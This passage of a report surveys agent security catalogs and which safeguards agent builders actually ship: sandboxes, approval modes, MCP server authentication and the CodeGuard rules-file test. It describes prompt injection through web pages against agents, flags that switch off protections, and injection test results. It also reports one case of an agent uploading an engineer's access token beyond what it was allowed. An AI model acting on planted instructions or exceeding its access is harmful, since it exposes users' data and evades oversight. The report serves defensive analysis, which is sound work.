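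OWASP is the obvious host. It has a large community of reviewers and a record of asking for public comment, and its website content is generally licensed for others to adapt and republish with credit. But it can be slow to publish revisions. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025) came out in July 2025, more than 15 months before version 2. That is fast enough for advice about architecture, since the reasons for isolating untrusted text haven't changed, but too slow for test scores, which a single new model can make obsolete.

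Keeping scores current would take a lot of work. Testing six patterns on four models with AgentDojo's 949 cases takes almost 23,000 runs, not counting runs of the unprotected agents needed for comparison. The NVIDIA study shows that a large company can manage work on that scale for one product. Volunteers probably couldn't do it several times a year without funding.

Funding creates a conflict of interest, because the companies most interested in a catalog often sell the protections it would assess. Zenity, for example, originally developed the Agent Control Standard, according to Forkast. TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance* names two Zenity employees, Bargury and Rock Lambros, as coordinators. Bargury also served on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's agentic top ten, and Sotiropoulos lists Lambros in the core team of the OWASP initiative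 behind it. The launch announcement on 01net.it, *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, states that no single company owns or controls the standard. Its open-source license means that others could develop their own versions, and its donation to OWASP should also help limit any one company's control. None of this suggests that the advice is wrong, and people who work on agent security every day are the natural authors. But a catalog should disclose who wrote and tested each entry, and a vendor's competitors or customers should be able to challenge it.

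Several competing catalogs offer some protection against both kinds of failure. A mistake in one doesn't automatically affect everyone, and a company can't shape all the advice by dominating one committee. Different catalogs can also suit different readers. A hospital's compliance officer may want the formal record of permissions that Milosevic and Rabhi provide, while a programmer building an email assistant needs the catalog by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. And a new design can be published without waiting for a committee to agree.

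The old security catalogs competed with one another and had nothing in common, so later researchers had to merge many duplicates and found gaps in many entries. A sensible compromise would be to share the format and the names while letting anyone write and test entries. Security researchers already do something similar with software vulnerabilities. Hundreds of organizations assign numbers in the same CVE system, and anyone can publish an analysis of a vulnerability under its number.

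For agent patterns, a small group could maintain the identifiers, the required fields and a public history of corrections. Two teams that disagreed about the plan-then-execute pattern could publish conflicting test results under the same entry, where a designer would see both. The group would also need the power to mark entries as withdrawn. A pattern in a research paper can't be marked this way, so a designer may still be following it years after someone has found a way to bypass it.

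## What agent builders have adopted

Evidence about what agent builders use comes mainly from product documentation, open-source code and scans of the servers that supply agents with tools. Approval controls and sandboxes are common in popular open-source agents, but tests against prompt injection are rare.

### Released products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of products. It covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025: 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work. The researchers used public information and didn't test the safeguards themselves. They asked the developers for corrections, but only four sent substantive comments.

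Of the 30 agents, 9 had a documented sandbox or virtual machine, 8 had documented limits on tools and 7 had documented defenses against prompt injection. Nine agents had no documented guardrails of any kind. Seven of the office platforms let customers set up guardrails but had no documented sandbox. When agents asked for approval depended on the type of product. Three command-line agents asked before editing files or running commands, while four browser agents asked only before risky steps such as logging in or paying.

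Some products may have safeguards that they do not document publicly. Of the 240 safety entries in the index (eight for each product), 135 had no public information, and only Claude Code had information on all eight. So the 9 sandboxes are a minimum, and the real number could be much higher.

Documentation can also make a product look better than it does in use. Staufer and colleagues record that ChatGPT's agent mode requires approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. Michael and Roesner tried it in May and June 2026 and found no way to set permissions for its remote browser. It also opened Gmail without asking, which ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode would not do. Both accounts may be right if the product asks about purchases but not email, or if OpenAI changed it in between.

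Surveys of organizations are less informative about safeguards. In mid-2025, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies, and 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues cite this survey with a warning about conflicts of interest and hype. The 62% figure doesn't show how many of those agents ran in a sandbox or had to ask before acting.

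### Open-source agents

Code is better evidence than a product page because outsiders can check it. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agents as they stood in May 2026. Each had at least 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. The first three counts in the table are minimums because the researchers counted safeguards only among projects with a particular risk.

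| Found in the project's files | Projects out of 157 |
|---|---|
| Approval or authorization controls | At least 143 (91%) |
| Sandboxing or other isolation | At least 107 (68%) |
| Rules on permitted actions | At least 102 (65%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (61%) |
| Tests with prompt injection or similar attacks | 8 (5%) |

The 91% overstates how many projects have a human checkpoint, because the category includes ordinary access control, such as requiring a login token for a program interface. The counts also include safeguards that are off by default or cover only one of several ways to take the same action. For example, an agent may ask for approval before running a command typed in its terminal window, but run the same command without asking when the request comes through a plug-in.

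Dai and colleagues found 148 projects whose agents could run commands on the host computer, and 45 of these had no sandbox. In one of them, hexstrike-ai, a request could reach the command line without a login. They also flagged 45 projects in which untrusted text could influence a later action. By their percentages, only one of the 45 had tests for such attacks. They describe these as situations that need review, not confirmed vulnerabilities. They didn't measure how often reviewers agreed, so small differences between the categories mean little.

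*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) tried to grade 30 public agent projects on a scale from zero to seven "stripes". Most of the researchers work for a company, Algen.AI. Language models rated the code and documentation, and fixed rules turned their ratings into a grade. Seventeen projects got one stripe, one got two, and the other 12 couldn't be graded because the models hadn't seen the necessary files.

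These grades are low partly because the scale requires evidence from actual runs for three or more stripes. They also depended on which files the judges saw. When Naik and colleagues changed the selection, only 11 of 22 projects kept the same grade. The study is therefore better evidence of how little one can prove from a repository than of how safe the 30 agents are.

### Tool servers

An agent's safety also depends on the tools it connects to. Twenty of the 30 products in the index support the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for connecting to tools. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) explains that an MCP server can run either on the user's own machine, where it shares the agent's trust boundary, or as a network service. A network service needs the same protections as any website, including a way to verify who is calling it.

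Many lack that protection. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 internet-facing servers tested live in July 2026 did not use OAuth, a common standard for granting access. Servers can use other kinds of login, and one that supplies public weather data may not need any, so a server without OAuth isn't necessarily unsafe. More worryingly, the researchers found 687 tools that could run shell commands and had no access controls.

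*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes a scan of the code behind 14,353 servers in an MCP registry. The scan found at least one weakness in 15.2% of them and a severe one in 11.1%, although correcting for false alarms lowered the second figure. Most of the severe cases were servers that accepted network connections without authentication.

The same study found a problem for any design that relies on a list of approved tools, as plan-then-execute does. Half of the servers with more than one published version had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. In 370 cases, the server had moved to a different host under the same name. A company could vet a tool and later send data to somebody else's machine without noticing. The registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so the company would have to save a copy of the definitions it approved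 and compare them with the current ones each time the agent connects.

### Defaults in coding agents

By default, OpenAI limits what Codex's commands can reach, while Anthropic mostly relies on reviewing what Claude Code is about to do. The table is based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and its page on sandboxing, from September and October 2026, and on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, from June 2026.

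| | Claude Code | Codex, on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off | On |
| Actions that don't need the user's approval | In auto mode, almost anything the automated reviewer allows; in manual mode, only reading | Reading files, and editing or running commands in the project folder |
| Network access for commands | No block beyond the review of each action | Off until the user approves it or changes the settings |
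| Sandbox on Windows itself | None | Yes |
| How to turn protection off | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` removes nearly all checks | `--yolo` removes the sandbox and the approval requests |

Claude Code used to ask about every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Since August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode. In September, sessions on Enterprise plans and through cloud providers still started in manual mode, and in late October Anthropic was still promising to warn Enterprise administrators before changing their default. The user handbook that lists auto mode as the default for every plan was therefore either ahead of the change or wrong.

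Users who turn on Claude Code's sandbox may get less protection than they expect. It covers only shell commands, so the agent's file-editing tools and local MCP servers run outside it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it by default. Until version 10.4, OpenSSH's server also kept running when part of its sandbox couldn't start.

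Codex runs under stricter limits on OpenAI's servers. A setup program can use the network and any stored passwords to install what the project needs. OpenAI then removes the passwords and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts work. The agent can't fetch anything the setup program missed, which is also a limitation of a package store filled in advance.

Codex has the stronger sandbox, but it resisted prompt injections less well in a test commissioned by Anthropic. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 injections, ten times each, on both products. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's optional automated reviewer. Most of the difference probably came from the models, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models even with permission checks turned off. The test is also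 weak evidence about either sandbox, because the attacks came through web browsing tools.

Agent frameworks leave more of these decisions to the programmer. A session built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for making agents, starts in manual mode. The programmer can list the tools the agent may use, but according to Anthropic, the software applies the permission mode before it reads that list. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the list restricts nothing, and only rules that explicitly forbid a tool still block it. In Cortex Code, the coding agent from the data company Snowflake, a user who bypasses approvals in one chat bypasses them for every project on the same machine, according to Snowflake's *Permission modes*.

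Default protections don't help users who turn them off. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed its permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands.

### Two products with weak defaults

Codex had no sandbox for Windows in September 2025, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access*, a secondhand account. Without one, OpenAI could either let the agent do whatever the user could do or restrict it so much that it would be of little use. OpenAI instead built a Windows sandbox, which its documentation described by June 2026. It already had sandboxes for other operating systems, so it knew the pattern, and the delay on Windows was due to engineering.

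Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, carries out a user's request without the approval steps that Staufer and colleagues describe for ChatGPT's agent. In 2025, security researchers found several ways to attack Comet, including putting instructions on a web page that it would follow as commands. Perplexity published research on resisting prompt injection, but the index records no sandbox, outside testing or safety evaluation for Comet itself.

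### Giving the catalog to the coding agent

Few designers consult catalogs, but many now use AI coding tools, which can consult a catalog every time they write code. According to the security vendor Wiz, most popular coding tools read "rules files", which contain standing instructions for a project or a company. A security team can put its advice there once instead of persuading every programmer to read it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Vibe Coding* recommends using rules files this way.

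Project CodeGuard is a set of security rules in this form. According to *Cisco's Project CodeGuard*, a post on xhack-net's personal blog, Cisco released it in October 2025 and gave it to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, in February 2026. *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*, by a Cisco employee with the username thbartle, describes the company's own test. Two agents, both using GPT-5, wrote code for the same 2,717 prompts. One could look up 22 CodeGuard rules and was instructed to check for relevant guidelines before writing. Scanning software then searched the code for security flaws.

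| Set of prompts | Number of prompts | Flaws found, without → with rules | Samples with no flaws found, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's own, based on common vulnerabilities | 680 | 107 → 65 | 88.8% → 92.2% |
| SecurityEval, from a university | 121 | 66 → 27 | 68.6% → 85.1% |
| CyberSecEval, from Meta | 1,916 | 242 → 172 | 91.2% → 93.1% |

The rules reduced the number of flaws by 36% overall, and the reduction was statistically significant in all three sets. The improvement looks smaller when measured by samples of code, since the scanners found a flaw in about 10.4% of samples without the rules and 7.5% with them. It is still worthwhile because the rules take a programmer almost no effort to use, and the two outside benchmarks make the result more convincing than a test on Cisco's prompts alone.

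In one example, a program had to load data sent by a user. The agent without rules used pickle, a Python format that can run an attacker's code when a program opens it. The agent with rules used JSON, which can't, but its program would fail if the sender still used pickle. The test relied on scanners and didn't check whether the code did its job, so some of the improvement may have come from changes that stopped the code from working. Scanners also miss flaws, and a rule may lead an agent to avoid exactly the code that scanners recognize.

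Only one of the two agents had also been told to check for guidelines, so the rules weren't the only difference between them. A third agent, told only to write secure code, would show how much the catalog itself adds. The test was about ordinary flaws such as SQL injection, which can be fixed by changing a few lines. It can't show whether a coding agent that has read the plan-then-execute entry would build a safer email assistant, which requires changing the structure of a whole system.

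Rules files also depend on the model to follow them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, contrasts such documents with scanners and automatic policy checks, which give the same result every time. Cisco warns that its rules don't guarantee secure code. With Google's libraries, by comparison, a program that breaks their rule won't compile. A shared rules file also creates a risk, because anyone who alters it can give instructions to every agent that loads it.

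CodeGuard doesn't seem to have many users yet. Its page in the add-on directory Claude Marketplaces, *project-codeguard/rules*, showed 426 GitHub stars in late October 2026. But a star is more like a bookmark than an installation, and a company can copy the rules without leaving a public trace.

### Private deployments and the influence of catalogs

Companies can make an agent much safer or much less safe than its defaults, and outsiders rarely find out because most companies don't publish their settings or mistakes. OpenAI has published some of the settings for its own staff, who must run Codex in a sandbox and need approval before it connects to an unfamiliar website. Anthropic, while promoting auto mode, reported that the health company Garner Health had made it the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic also keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior and has disclosed a few entries,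 including one about an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

The safeguards in these products are also hard to connect to a catalog. Anthropic explained its change to auto mode by citing its usage records and tests, not a published pattern. Sandboxes and approval requests appear in both catalogs and products, but the catalogs may have copied the products, as happened with OpenSSH. The CodeGuard test, an experiment, is the clearest case of a written collection changing what gets built.

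Rules files could make this easier to study in real projects. A programmer who reads a catalog leaves no record, but programmers often keep a rules file in the project's repository, which records when they added it. Researchers could compare code written before and after that date with code from similar projects that never added one.
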